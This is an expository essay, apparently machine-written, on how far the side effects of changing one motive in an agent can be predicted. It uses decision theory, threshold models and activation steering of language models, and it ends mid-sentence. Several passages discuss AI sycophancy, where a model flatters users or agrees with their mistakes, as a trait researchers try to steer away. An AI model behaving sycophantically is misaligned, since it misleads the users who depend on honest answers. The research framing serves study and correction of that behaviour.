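# Predicting the effects of altering a single motivational parameter in a complex agent

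## What counts as changing one motive, and what would count as predicting the result?

A motivational parameter is one adjustable feature of what an agent wants or is disposed to do, such as the weight a person gives to other people's welfare, how hard an animal will work for food, or how readily an AI system agrees with its user. People often try to alter such features. Doctors prescribe drugs that dampen a craving, breeders select dogs for tameness, and developers retrain chatbots that flatter. Whoever makes the change usually has one result in mind, but it may also disturb the agent's habits, beliefs and relationships. The question is how much of that disturbance anyone can predict before observing the changed agent.

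Several fields work on parts of this problem. Philosophers of causation have tried to define a clean change to one variable, and economists have long argued over how exact a forecast about a complex system can be. In AI research, where the problem has become practical, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) pose it in much the same way. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* examines whether a developer can forecast, before strengthening or weakening one of a language model's behaviours, what else will change in the model.

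### Agents and plans

An agent is anything that chooses actions based on its goals and beliefs. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a stricter test, which is whether the system would adapt its plan if its actions affected the world differently. (A plan, or "policy" in the technical literature, is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation.) A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit passes, because it would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly does not pass, because it would stay the same if the pipe were widened.

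Their smallest worked case is a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. The mouse picks left or right, moves the way it picked with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Getting the cheese is worth 1 to the mouse and missing it is worth 0, so picking right has an expected value of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and picking left only 0.30. The mouse therefore picks right. Its only motive is the value of 1 it places on cheese. If that value is changed to −1, so that the mouse dislikes cheese, it picks left by the same calculation.

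Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes made before the agent settles its plan from changes made after. If the mouse has already settled its plan, the −1 doesn't affect where it goes. The same is true of many AI systems. Once developers have trained a system by reward and frozen it, a new reward changes nothing until someone trains it again. Kenton and colleagues therefore generally count the training process and the frozen system together as the agent, not the frozen system alone. Under the looser definition, which requires only that an agent choose in light of its goals and beliefs, the frozen system also counts as an agent by itself.

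### A colleague who needs more approval

Suppose an engineer who reviews other people's designs comes to work one Monday with a stronger need for approval, but with the same knowledge, skills and job she had on Friday. An intervention in the full sense is a deliberate change like this to one motivational parameter that leaves the rest of the agent untouched at the moment of the change.

Her choices shift first. She softens her reviews and agrees sooner in meetings. If the aim was to make her easier to work with, her gentler manner is the target effect, meaning the change in behaviour the intervention was meant to produce. Any other change in behaviour, belief or circumstance that it causes is a side effect, whether welcome or not. An example would be her failure to mention a design fault she had noticed.

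Other people then respond to her, and their response is already hard to predict. Research on ingratiation, the workplace habit of winning people over through flattery, agreement and favours, has found that it can help or harm the person who uses it. *When and How Ingratiation Boosts Coworker-Directed Cooperative Behavior* lists better performance ratings and promotions among the results of ingratiation towards superiors, but also lists cases in which superiors undermined the person who tried it. Ingratiation is a tactic rather than a motive like the need for approval, so the match is loose, but people could plausibly respond to the engineer's new manner in either way.

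Colleagues who have learnt that praise pleases her may then bring her praise and take bad news to someone else. Park, Westphal and Stern (2011), in *Set up for a Fall*, studied the effects of flattery on American chief executives, using surveys of executives and board members from 2001 to 2007. Flattery and agreement from colleagues were associated with more overconfidence in the executives' own judgement, and made them less likely to change a failing strategy. Colleagues flattered these executives because of their high status, and nobody had raised the executives' need for approval, so the study supports the step from flattery to mistaken belief but doesn't test the earlier steps.

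*Sincere praise and flattery*, a study of brain activity, links a strong tendency to seek praise with filtering out negative feedback. If that holds for the engineer, her beliefs will drift even if her colleagues stay frank.

Personality psychologists have names for the ways a disposition and its surroundings shape each other. *Victimization experiences and the stabilization of victim sensitivity* lists four: reactive, evocative, selective and manipulative. The engineer may read a curt email as a rebuff (reactive), draw flattery or contempt from others (evocative), move to a friendlier team (selective), or persuade her present team to give criticism only in private (manipulative). All four begin with the same altered motive, and each changes the conditions in which that motive later operates.

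### Clean changes and messy ones

Nobody can directly increase just one of an engineer's needs. A manager might try by hinting at redundancies, and the engineer's reviews might well soften, but perhaps only because she now fears for her job. Philosophers call this kind of intervention fat-handed because it changes several things at once. The ideal is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes as a "surgical" change.

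The entry sets out four conditions for an intervention, which can be applied to the engineer. First, the intervention alone must set her need for approval. Second, it must not affect the outcome by another route, as the hint about redundancies does. Third, it must not be caused by something that separately affects the outcome. A manager who acts because of a reorganisation that is unsettling the whole office breaks this condition. Fourth, it must leave the other causes of the outcome unchanged, except those that the altered need itself changes. Because of this exception, a surgical change to her need can still have side effects on anything downstream of it.

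The size of an effect is then a difference between two cases. For any outcome *Y*, such as the number of faults she reports in a month:

effect on *Y* = *Y*(need set high, *B*) − *Y*(need set low, *B*)

*B* stands for the background, meaning the values of all the other causes of *Y*. It can be left out of the formula only if the effects of the causes simply add up. If an engineer's need for approval rises, she might report as many faults as before under a manager who rewards bluntness, but half as many under a touchy one. *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, a paper on the economist Friedrich Hayek's method, quotes at length the conclusion he drew from this kind of dependence: in a complex system, a "law" linking one variable to another holds for only one set of values of all the other parameters, and changes whenever any of them does. "More need for approval means fewer reported faults" would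 be a law of this sort, holding in one office only until conditions there changed.

### A number in a formula and a name for a trait

In a designed agent the parameter may be there to point at. A programmer could write a scheduling assistant that ranks its options by

*U* = (quality of the work) + *w* × (approval from users)

and raise *w* from 0.2 to 0.4. What that does to the assistant's behaviour may be hard to foresee, but there is no doubt about what the programmer changed.

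The engineer's "need for approval" is a label that observers give to a pattern in what she does and feels, not a parameter like *w*. Several things inside her could produce the pattern, such as a wish to be liked, a dread of quarrels, or a calculation about promotion. Raising one of them might look much like raising another for a week or two, until agreeing with everybody stops helping her career and the effects differ.

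Language models raise the same difficulty, because they acquire their dispositions in training rather than having them written in. Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too much, is an example. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) reports that experts recognise unwarranted praise as sycophantic fairly consistently but disagree about many other candidate behaviours, so it is unclear exactly which behaviours the label covers. The label may also cover more than one mechanism inside the model. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) argue from their experiments that flattering users and agreeing with their mistakes depend on separate internal patterns, which a researcher can strengthen one at a time. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) hypothesises that the same outward sycophancy might come from a flexible, sentimental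 and incurious character, or from low fairness, which would turn agreement into a tool for social advantage. If something like this is right, "turn sycophancy down" describes several different interventions, which may well have different side effects.

When developers train a system by reward, the weight on approval is in the reward formula, outside the system, so it can also mislead us about the system's motives. The trained system may have learned to seek approval, or something that merely correlated with approval during training.

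### How developers change a language model

A language model continues a text one small piece at a time. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of connection strengths adjusted during training. As the model reads and writes, each of its layers passes on a long list of numbers called activations.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples, or on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the model's connection strengths to make the wanted answers slightly more likely. The changes last. The algorithm commonly adjusts a great many connection strengths at once, though developers can freeze some layers, and nobody picks out a number that represents the motive.

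Steering leaves the connection strengths alone and adds something to the activations while the model runs. In the method that Vennemeyer and colleagues use, a researcher collects answers that show the trait and answers that do not, records the activations at one layer for each, and subtracts the second average from the first. With only two numbers per list, averages of (3, 1) and (1, 2) would give the direction (2, −1). The researcher then adds a multiple of that direction at the same layer:

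*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

where *h* is the original list, *v* the direction and *α* the strength. With *α* at 0.5, the example adds (1, −0.5). A positive *α* strengthens the trait, a negative one weakens it, and setting *α* to zero restores the original model exactly.

A computer can record either change exactly, but that doesn't establish that it is a change to one motive. For steering, at least, there is a first check. Ong and colleagues accept a direction only if adding it reliably changes the behaviour it is named after. They confirm this target effect, which they call the self-effect, before they look for side effects.

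### Grades of prediction

Forecasts about the engineer can claim very different amounts.

| What the forecast gives | Example | What the forecaster needs |
|---|---|---|
| That something else will change | "More than her manner will be different by summer." | Some reason to think that the motive connects to other things |
| Which things | "Her reviews, her standing and the news that reaches her." | A map of what depends on what |
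| In which direction | "She will hear about fewer problems." | The sign of each link, and its size where links conflict |
| By how much | "She will hear about half as many." | The size of every important link, and the starting point |
| The exact course of events | "On 3 June a junior engineer hides a cracked bracket from her." | Every fact that bears on the events |

The weakest forecasts are nearly always true because they rule out almost nothing, which also makes them nearly useless. *Lesser Degrees of Explanation* presents a scale from 0, for a statement that excludes no possible event, to 1, for one that excludes every event but one. Hayek (1974), in *The Pretence of Knowledge*, thought economists could generally hope for something in between, which he called pattern predictions. These describe general attributes of the structure that will form, without specific statements about its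 individual elements.

A method can do well at one grade and fail at the next because the next requires different information. Suppose the engineer's warmer manner puts people at ease, so she hears four more frank warnings a month, but her loss of authority means she hears five fewer, for a net loss of one. A forecaster who estimates the first effect at six instead of four would predict a net gain of one. That forecaster has correctly identified what is affected and the sign of each link, but gets the overall direction wrong.

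Predicting side effects from the similarity between two traits can fail because a similarity measure gives the same result whichever trait comes first, while each trait may affect the other differently. In one small model, Ong and colleagues found that steering towards thoroughness increased admissions of uncertainty, while steering towards admissions of uncertainty reduced thoroughness. A similarity measure could correctly flag the two traits as connected, but it couldn't predict that the effects would run in opposite directions.

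The grades also don't form a strict order. Some things about an agent change a lot whatever one does to it, so a person who knows the engineer well might confidently predict that her mood will swing without knowing which way. Ong and colleagues therefore treat the size and direction of a side effect as two separate forecasting tasks.

There is also more than one kind of ignorance. Hayek stressed missing data, as when everyone knows that the manager's temper matters but not what it will be like in May. *Lesser Degrees of Explanation* adds the case in which the theory itself is missing a part. If no one has realised that a client reads the engineer's reviews, no one will predict the client's reaction, even with perfect data on everything else. Missing data mostly makes it hard to predict the size of changes, and their direction where links conflict, while a gap in the theory interferes with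 the earlier step of identifying which things will change.

A survey may show that people with a stronger need for approval report fewer faults on average, but this isn't enough to predict whether a particular engineer will. When chance is involved, as it is when a language model picks among likely next words, even a perfect forecaster could give only the correct probability of each outcome.

### Simulation and shortcuts

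The most direct way to find out is by simulation, running the changed agent, or a faithful copy, in its surroundings and watching what it does. For the engineer, this would mean making the change and waiting a year. Simulating her with a copy would also require simulating her colleagues, since much of the result depends on how they react.

Language models are far easier to copy and rerun. Ong and colleagues measured the side effects of steering by generating about 128,000 texts from each model they studied and having a second model score every text on 67 behaviours. However, they fixed the 96 prompts in advance, so no user came back the next day more trusting or more irritated. Researchers can learn a lot from such tests about an agent's immediate choices, but nothing about the later effects that made the engineer's case difficult.

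A partial simulation runs the system for only a short time or uses a smaller copy of it. A week's trial with the engineer would reveal her softer reviews in detail, but it would probably miss the loss of frank advice, because colleagues need time to learn what she likes to hear. With a smaller copy, a process too slight to include may become important at full size, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with models of earthquakes. For example, an office of three, where everyone hears everything, could not reproduce the way bad news gets lost in a firm of three thousand.

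A shortcut is a way of predicting the result that takes much less work than simulation. It need not be accurate, and may predict the direction of a change well but its size poorly. Whether every complex agent allows a shortcut is a separate question, with its own formal limits. Ong and colleagues propose a shortcut that uses text from the unsteered model to estimate how an added direction would travel through the later layers. The method needs no steered text, but they still needed the 128,000 texts to test its forecasts.

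## How does a plan depend on the weight given to one goal?

The easiest agent to predict should be one that works alone, knows every plan open to it and always picks the best. Suppose such an agent has three plans, each of which brings some welfare to the agent itself and some to other people. The motivational parameter is *w*, the weight the agent gives to others, and the agent picks the plan with the highest

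score = (payoff to self) + *w* × (payoff to others)

| Plan | Self | Others | Score | At *w* = 0.60 | At *w* = 0.65 | At *w* = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 + 6*w* | 9.6 | 9.9 | 10.2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 10*w* | 6 | 6.5 | 7 |

A and B tie when 10 = 6 + 6*w*, which gives *w* = 2/3. B and C tie when 6 + 6*w* = 10*w*, which gives *w* = 1.5. So the agent follows A when *w* is below 2/3, B when it is between 2/3 and 1.5, and C when it is above 1.5.

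Raising the weight *w* from 0.60 to 0.65 changes nothing. Raising it by another 0.05, to 0.70, replaces the whole plan, reducing the agent's own payoff from 10 to 6 and increasing other people's from 0 to 6. Someone who tried only one of these increases might decide that the weight is irrelevant or that the agent is extremely sensitive to it, depending on which increase they tried.

Whether 0.05 is a small change also depends on the units used to measure each goal. If other people's welfare were measured in units a tenth of the size, B would bring them 60 and C 100, and the agent would switch plans at weights of about 0.07 and 0.15. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, warn that a goal measured on a much larger scale than the others can dominate an agent's choices even with a small weight.

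Even an abrupt change in the agent's plan can be predictable, because anyone who has the table can name the plan at every value of *w*. But tables like this soon become too long to write out. An agent with five possible actions in each of five situations has 5⁵ = 3,125 plans.

### The best score and the plan behind it

Plotted against *w*, each plan's score is a straight line whose height at *w* = 0 is the payoff to self and whose slope is the payoff to others. The agent always chooses the plan with the highest line, so its best score stays at 10 until *w* reaches 2/3, then rises by 6 per unit of *w* until 1.5, and by 10 per unit after that. This best score is piecewise linear, meaning it consists of straight stretches. It is also convex, meaning it only bends upwards, because a line that overtakes another as *w* rises must be steeper. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*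 (2014) describes the same shape for agents in general that add up their goals with fixed weights.

The slope at any point is the amount the current plan delivers to others. This is a case of what economists call the envelope theorem. *Hybrid Energy-Aware Reward Shaping* (2026) applies the theorem to an agent that is penalized for using energy. As the weight on the penalty rises, the best score falls at a rate equal to the energy the current plan is expected to use. A forecaster can therefore work out how fast the score will change without finding a new plan.

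The score is a poor guide to behaviour. Between *w* = 0.65 and *w* = 0.70, the best score rises only from 10 to 10.2, while the agent changes everything it does. *Hybrid Energy-Aware Reward Shaping* presents a theorem on the continuity of the best plan, but its inequality limits only the change in performance, so an agent could switch to a completely different plan without violating it.

Convexity does settle one question about behaviour. Suppose the plan with payoffs (*s*, *o*) is best at weight *w*, and the plan with payoffs (*s*′, *o*′) is best at a higher weight *w*′. Each plan must score at least as well as the other at its own weight:

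*s* + *wo* ≥ *s*′ + *wo*′ and *s*′ + *w*′*o*′ ≥ *s* + *w*′*o*

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling gives (*w*′ − *w*)(*o*′ − *o*) ≥ 0, so if *w*′ > *w*, *o*′ is at least as large as *o*. An agent of this kind never does less for others when it cares more about them. We can therefore predict the direction of any change in the total payoff to others without examining the agent's plans.

Side effects come with no such guarantee. Suppose plan A involves two hours of travel a week, B nine hours and C one hour, and the agent doesn't mind travelling. As *w* rises, its travel jumps up at 2/3 and drops at 1.5. Predicting these changes requires knowing how much travel each plan involves.

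### Why ties make a plan jump

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves a general version of the jump at 2/3. In each situation, or state, Xu's agent chooses an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state. The probability of moving to each state depends on the old state and the action. A reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by *γ* to the power *t*, where *γ* is at least 0 and less than 1, so later rewards count for less.

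The proof also assumes that the states and actions form compact spaces, a condition that any finite set meets, and that rewards and the probabilities of the next state vary continuously with the state and action. These assumptions are mild, and a language model with a finite vocabulary and a limit on text length satisfies them automatically.

The value of an action in a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and behaves optimally afterwards. If no reward changes by more than *δ*, no value changes by more than *δ*/(1 − *γ*), because the worst case is a change of *δ* now, *γδ* at the next step, *γ*²*δ* at the one after, and so on. Values therefore change smoothly with rewards, but the change in value can be up to 10 times *δ* when *γ* = 0.9 and up to 100 times *δ* when *γ* = 0.99.

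When an agent always picks the action with the highest value, a tiny change in rewards can abruptly change its plan. If every state has a single best action under the original rewards and all rewards close to them, the plan changes continuously with the rewards, and with finitely many actions a small enough change has no effect. But suppose two actions tie for best in some state and the agent takes the first. Xu raises the second action's value by a tiny amount *ε*, leaves the other tied values unchanged, and works backwards to find rewards that would produce exactly these values. The new rewards differ from the old by at most (1 + *γ*)*ε*, which can be arbitrarily small, yet the second action is now the only best one. The plan still changes abruptly if the agent splits its choices evenly between tied actions. When one of *m* tied actions becomes the only best one, the agent moves a share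 (*m* − 1)/*m* of its choices to it, which is half with two actions and nine-tenths with ten.

Xu's theorem allows any small change in the rewards, but a change in *w* can break a tie only between plans that differ in what they bring to others. If the agent had a second plan with the same payoffs as B, (6, 6), no value of *w* would make it prefer one to the other. The choice would depend on something other than *w*, and so would any side effect that only one of the two plans has.

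The number of ties depends on the agent. With A, B and C, ties occur at only two values of *w*. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*, Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024) note that there is no general formula for getting the best plan from the rewards. They find that the relation tends to be continuous except for sparse jumps, though they add that one could contrive exceptions. Xu expects far more ties in language, where many phrasings are equally good. When developers reward a model only for its final answer, all lines of reasoning that reach the right answer tie. Experiments would have to show whether trained language models actually jump.

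A forecaster who knows the best action's lead over the runner-up can rule out a jump. Pokou (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes*, calls this lead the action gap and proves that if no value shifts by more than *ε*, the choice can change only where the gap is 2*ε* or less. The factor of 2 allows for the leader losing *ε* while its rival gains *ε*. At *w* = 0.60, A leads B by 0.4. Raising *w* by *d* adds nothing to A's score, 6*d* to B's and 10*d* to C's. The largest change is 10*d*, so by this test the plan cannot change while 20*d* is less than 0.4. That covers increases of less than 0.02, although the actual switch is 0.067 away. The test is reliable but conservative, and more so for agents that look far ahead. With *γ* = 0.99, Xu's multiplier means that the gap must be more than 200 times the largest change in reward.

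When a change in the weight *w* makes an agent switch plans, often only one entry in the plan changes. Li and colleagues study agents with finitely many states and actions that may start in any state. They prove that, in all but a vanishingly small share of possible worlds, neighbouring plans on the frontier of best trade-offs differ in what the agent does in a single state. As *w* rises, such an agent therefore revises its plan one entry at a time. Changing one entry can still change much of what the agent goes on to do. A traveller who takes a different turn at the first junction may pass through entirely different towns, even though the instructions for every town stay the same.

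### Softening the choice

An agent that chooses with a little randomness doesn't jump. Entropy regularisation produces such an agent by adding a bonus for keeping its options open, measured by the entropy, or spread, of its choices. For a single decision, the probability of each option is then proportional to exp(score/*α*), where *α* sets the size of the bonus. With only A and B available,

probability of B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(6*w* − 4)/*α*))

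because 6*w* − 4 is B's lead over A.

| | *w* = 0.60 | *w* = 0.65 | *w* = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the best | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| *α* = 0.1 | 2% | 27% | 88% |
| *α* = 0.5 | 31% | 45% | 60% |

With *α* = 0.5, the two increases now have nearly the same effect, 14 and 15 percentage points. The drawback of this smoothness is that at *w* = 0.60 this agent picks B almost a third of the time, although A scores higher.

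Xu proves that the softened plan varies continuously with the rewards for any *α* above zero. If no reward changes by more than *δ*, the total shift of probability in any state is at most *δ*/(2*α*(1 − *γ*)). In the example, raising *w* by 0.05 adds 0.3 to B's score, so with *α* = 0.5 and a single decision (*γ* = 0) the limit is 30 percentage points, about twice the true shift. For a far-sighted agent with *γ* = 0.99, the limit is 3,000 percentage points, which is uninformative because no shift can exceed 100. A small enough change still has a small effect on such an agent, but it may have to be far smaller than any change a developer would bother to make.

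Changing how the agent combines its goals can also prevent sudden jumps in the outcome, without adding randomness. In *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) use an agent that judges outcomes by how far each goal falls short of an ideal level, rather than by adding up weighted payoffs. A smooth formula makes the largest weighted shortfall count most. They prove that every set of weights then leads to exactly one best outcome, and that this outcome changes continuously with the weights as long as none gets too close to zero.

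The unsmoothed version can be worked out by hand. Suppose the ideal is (10, 10) and the agent chooses between A and B by tossing a biased coin. It sets the bias to minimize the larger of its own shortfall and *w* times the shortfall of others. It then picks B with probability 10*w*/(4 + 6*w*), which is 79% at *w* = 0.60, 82% at 0.65 and 85% at 0.70. The plans and weights are the same as before, but the choice now shifts gradually instead of jumping. To predict how an agent will respond to a new weight, a forecaster therefore needs to know how the agent trades one goal off against another, as well as the weight and the options.

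### Small changes: the slope at the current choice

When an agent chooses an amount and not an item from a list, calculus can often predict its response to a small change. Suppose it decides how much, *x*, of a budget to give away, and maximises *s*(*x*) + *w* × *o*(*x*), where *s* is the benefit to itself and *o* the benefit to others. At the best amount the two marginal effects balance, so *s*′(*x*) + *w* × *o*′(*x*) = 0. The implicit function theorem gives the rate at which *x* must move to keep them balanced as *w* changes:

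d*x*/d*w* = −*o*′(*x*) / (*s*″(*x*) + *w* × *o*″(*x*))

The right side of the equation describes the agent at its present choice. The numerator measures how much an extra unit helps others, and the denominator measures how sharply the agent's score falls on either side of its best amount. A slight change in *w* hardly changes the agent's choice if the score has a sharp peak, but can change it a lot if the peak is nearly flat.

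If an agent has a budget of 10 and its benefits are the logarithms of what it keeps and what it gives, the best gift at *w* = 0.60 is 3.75. The formula gives a slope of about 3.91 at that point, so the predicted gift at *w* = 0.70 is 3.75 + 0.10 × 3.91 = 4.14. The true best gift at that weight is 4.12.

In the softened choice between A and B, the probability *p* of picking B rises with *w* at a rate of 6*p*(1 − *p*)/*α*, which is about 2.97 at *w* = 0.65 with *α* = 0.5. A straight line with this slope gives 59.9% at *w* = 0.70, which is correct to the first decimal place, but 149% at *w* = 1, where the true probability is 98%.

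The method fails over long distances, and it also doesn't account for options that aren't close to the current one. For the agent that always picks the best of A, B and C, the slope at *w* = 0.65 is zero, so the forecast for 0.70 is no change. This can also happen with continuous choices when the score has several peaks. The formula follows the peak the agent is on and doesn't show when a distant peak is about to become higher. When the two peaks are equally high, the slope of the best choice is undefined.

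### Direction alone

A forecaster may need to know only which way the agent will move. Economists call the study of how a choice responds to a parameter "comparative statics", and "monotone" comparative statics covers the conditions under which the response can go only one way. *The comparative statics of persuasion* (2022) lists Topkis (1978) and Milgrom and Shannon (1994) among the general works on which changes in an agent's objective lead it to choose a higher action.

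The options first need an order, for example by how much they help others. The main condition is single crossing, which means that if a higher option is at least as good as a lower one at some weight, it remains so at every larger weight. A simpler and stricter condition is that the higher option's lead grows with the weight. B's lead over A is 6*w* − 4 and C's lead over B is 4*w* − 6. Both grow with *w*, so the agent never moves back down the list as *w* rises.

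The forecaster only needs to know that C does more for others than B, and B more than A, not the payoffs or switching points. The method also works when the agent's choice jumps. Ties cause only a small difficulty, since an agent that is indifferent between two options may take either. However, the method doesn't predict how far the agent will move, or whether a particular increase in the weight will move it at all.

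The theory extends to agents that are unsure about the world. *Testing Single Crossing Property with Stochastic Choice Data* (2025) cites a result by Athey (2002) on agents that act on a signal, such as a weather report. If the agent's preferences satisfy single crossing, and higher signals make higher states of the world more likely, then higher signals lead to higher actions. The guarantee can fail if either condition is missing. Quah and Strulovici (2009) show that a weaker condition can replace single crossing when the set of options is fixed. For decisions made in sequence, *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) credits Topkis with pioneering the use of supermodularity, a condition under which the parts of a decision reinforce one another.

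That condition becomes important when the agent makes several linked choices at once. Milgrom and Shannon's theorem uses a weaker form of it. *A Constructive Characterization of Optimal Bundling* (2025) notes that this weaker form is trivially satisfied when the options form a single ranking, as A, B and C do. But in the problem that paper studies, how a seller should package goods, single crossing alone doesn't guarantee that the choice moves in one direction.

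Problems arise when choices compete. Suppose an agent can donate money, volunteer its time, do both or do neither. Volunteering takes up hours the agent would otherwise be paid for, so it has little money left to donate and donating becomes a greater sacrifice.

| Choice | Self | Others | Score at *w* = 0.7 | Score at *w* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Donate | 7 | 5 | 10.5 | 11.5 |
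| Volunteer | 3 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Both | −5 | 12 | 3.4 | 5.8 |

When *w* rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the agent begins to volunteer and stops donating. The total benefit to others rises from 5 to 10, as it must, but a charity that looked only at donations would conclude that the agent had become less generous. Greater concern for others can therefore reduce some helpful acts, even when the agent optimises perfectly.

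### Re-scoring the plans already known

Someone who has already worked out what each plan leads to doesn't need to repeat that work when a weight changes. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) build a method on this idea in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. They write the reward at each step as a weighted sum of features, which are measurable aspects of what happens. For each plan, they then record the expected discounted total of every feature from each starting point, and call these totals successor features. The plan's value under any set of weights is the sum of these totals, each multiplied by its weight.

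The pairs (10, 0), (6, 6) and (0, 10) are a simple example of successor features. Learning that B brings 6 to the agent and 6 to others might require following B for a year, but after that, calculating its score at *w* = 0.70 takes one multiplication and one addition. Barreto and colleagues give the example of an animal for which food and water become more or less desirable as it gets hungry or thirsty. The weights change several times a day while the surroundings stay the same, so the animal would gain a lot from being able to re-score the plans it already knows.

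The record for each plan can also include features that the agent doesn't care about. If it includes hours of travel, for example, a forecaster can find the best plan under the new weight and see how much travel it involves. Of the methods that don't solve the agent's problem again, only re-scoring predicts the size of side effects as easily as the size of the target effect, and it can do so only for recorded features.

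Re-scoring can also combine plans. In each state, the agent finds which known plan would score highest from there, takes that plan's first step, and repeats this in the next state. Barreto and colleagues prove that the resulting behaviour is at least as good as every plan on the list. If the recorded values are wrong by up to *ε*, the guarantee weakens by 2*ε*/(1 − *γ*).

A plan that scores at least as well as every known plan may not be the best possible. Suppose a fourth plan, D, has payoffs (9, 5) but is not on the list. Its score is 9 + 5*w*. It overtakes A at *w* = 0.2, and C overtakes it at *w* = 1.8. B would overtake D only at *w* = 3, where C is already far ahead of both, so with D available the agent never chooses B.

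| *w* | Forecast from A, B and C | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | A | A |
| 0.2 to 2/3 | A | D |
| 2/3 to 1.5 | B | D |
| 1.5 to 1.8 | C | D |
| Above 1.8 | C | C |

The forecast is wrong everywhere between 0.2 and 1.8. It predicts a large change between 0.65 and 0.70, where the agent's plan stays the same, and misses the real switch at 0.2, where the agent gives up 1 to bring others 5. Barreto and colleagues' guarantee still holds, since D's score of 12.3 at *w* = 2/3 is no lower than the 10 that A and B achieve there, but a lower limit on an agent's performance is of little help in predicting its behavior.

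If the agent itself knows only A, B and C, the forecast is correct until the agent discovers D, which may be long after the intervention.

Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) prove in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* that re-scoring the list gives the best behaviour for every set of weights if the list contains a best plan for each way of weighting the goals. Such a list is called a convex coverage set, and A, C and D form one in the example. The paper also shows how to limit the possible loss when the list is incomplete.

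Their method for completing a list, optimistic linear support, solves the agent's problem at a few well-chosen weights. To cover every *w* from 0 to 2, one could start at the two ends, which gives A and C. These tie at *w* = 1, and solving the problem there gives D, which scores higher. D ties with A at 0.2 and with C at 1.8, and solving at those weights finds nothing better. The search can then stop because the best score is convex, so between two solved weights it cannot rise above the straight line joining the best scores at those weights, and the scores of A, D and C already lie on those lines. The five solutions determine the agent's behaviour at every weight in the range, and none of them is B.

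Li and colleagues solve the problem once, then move along the frontier by comparing each plan with those that differ from it in a single state, so they don't need to search over weights. Either approach takes much less computation than solving the problem at hundreds of weights. Both still require solving it at least once, which nobody can do for a person or a large AI system.

B disappears because the agent adds up the payoffs. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* describes a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, though there may be no prices at which that site earns the most. Similarly, an agent that had to commit to one plan and refused to leave others with less than 6 would choose B at low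 values of *w*. If it could choose at random, it would do better to mix D and C. Picking C one time in five and D otherwise also brings others 6 on average, and leaves the agent with 7.2.

### Agents that do not pick the best plan

The proof of the target effect's direction assumes that the agent always chooses the plan with the highest score. The guarantee still holds on average for the softened agent, because that agent maximises its expected score plus the entropy bonus. Agents that choose in other ways may not have this guarantee.

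Suppose an agent considers B, then C, then A, and takes the first plan that scores at least 18. At *w* = 1.9, B scores only 17.4, so the agent moves on to C, which scores 19 and gives others 10. At *w* = 2.1, B scores 18.6, so the agent takes B, which gives others 6. Others therefore receive less even though the agent gives their welfare more weight. To predict this, a forecaster would need to know the agent's standard and the order of its search as well as the payoffs.

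An agent may be reluctant to change plans. If it abandons its current plan only for one that scores more than 1 point higher, it switches from A to B when *w* rises above 0.83, but doesn't switch back until *w* falls below 0.5. Between those values, its plan depends on earlier values of *w*, so lowering the weight again after a trial increase may not restore the original plan.

Xu acknowledges that the theory describes the best plan, while real training takes many noisy steps, and this noise can keep a system drifting between plans that are nearly tied. Two training runs with the same new weight could therefore end with different plans.

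Even for a perfect optimiser, the calculations hold only if the payoffs stay the same. If other people treat the agent differently once it starts following B, B's payoff may no longer be 6.

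## How do other agents' reactions alter the outcome?

When an agent lives among others, the results of its actions depend partly on what they do, and a change in its motives can lead them to act differently. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) shows that a slight change in one person can have large effects. Its example is a crowd of 100 people who might start a riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins. At the threshold, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks. Joining gets safer as the riot grows, because the police are less likely to catch any particular rioter, so someone who becomes slightly more afraid of arrest will have a slightly higher threshold.

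Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins. The person with threshold 2 then sees two rioters and joins, and the riot keeps growing until the person with threshold 99 joins and all 100 people are rioting.

If the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, the window would still break, but nobody would be willing to join a single rioter, so the riot would end with one. Granovetter imagines newspapers describing the first crowd as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching one troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same in both.

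Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, give the exact condition for everyone to join. For every whole number *L* from 0 to 99, more than *L* people must have thresholds of *L* or less. In the original crowd, exactly *L* + 1 people do, which is the minimum required. After the change, the condition fails at *L* = 1 because only one person has a threshold of 1 or less.

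The same small change can have very different effects depending on whose threshold changes. Raising one person's threshold from 50 to 51 would stop the riot at 50 people, while raising the last person's from 99 to 100 would keep only that person out. Lowering anyone's threshold would change nothing, since everyone riots already. The average threshold is a poor guide to these effects, since either increase moves it only from 49.50 to 49.51.

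A forecaster with the full list of thresholds can work out the result quickly. If 60% of the crowd are rioting now, the share rioting at the next step is the share with thresholds of 60% or less. In general,

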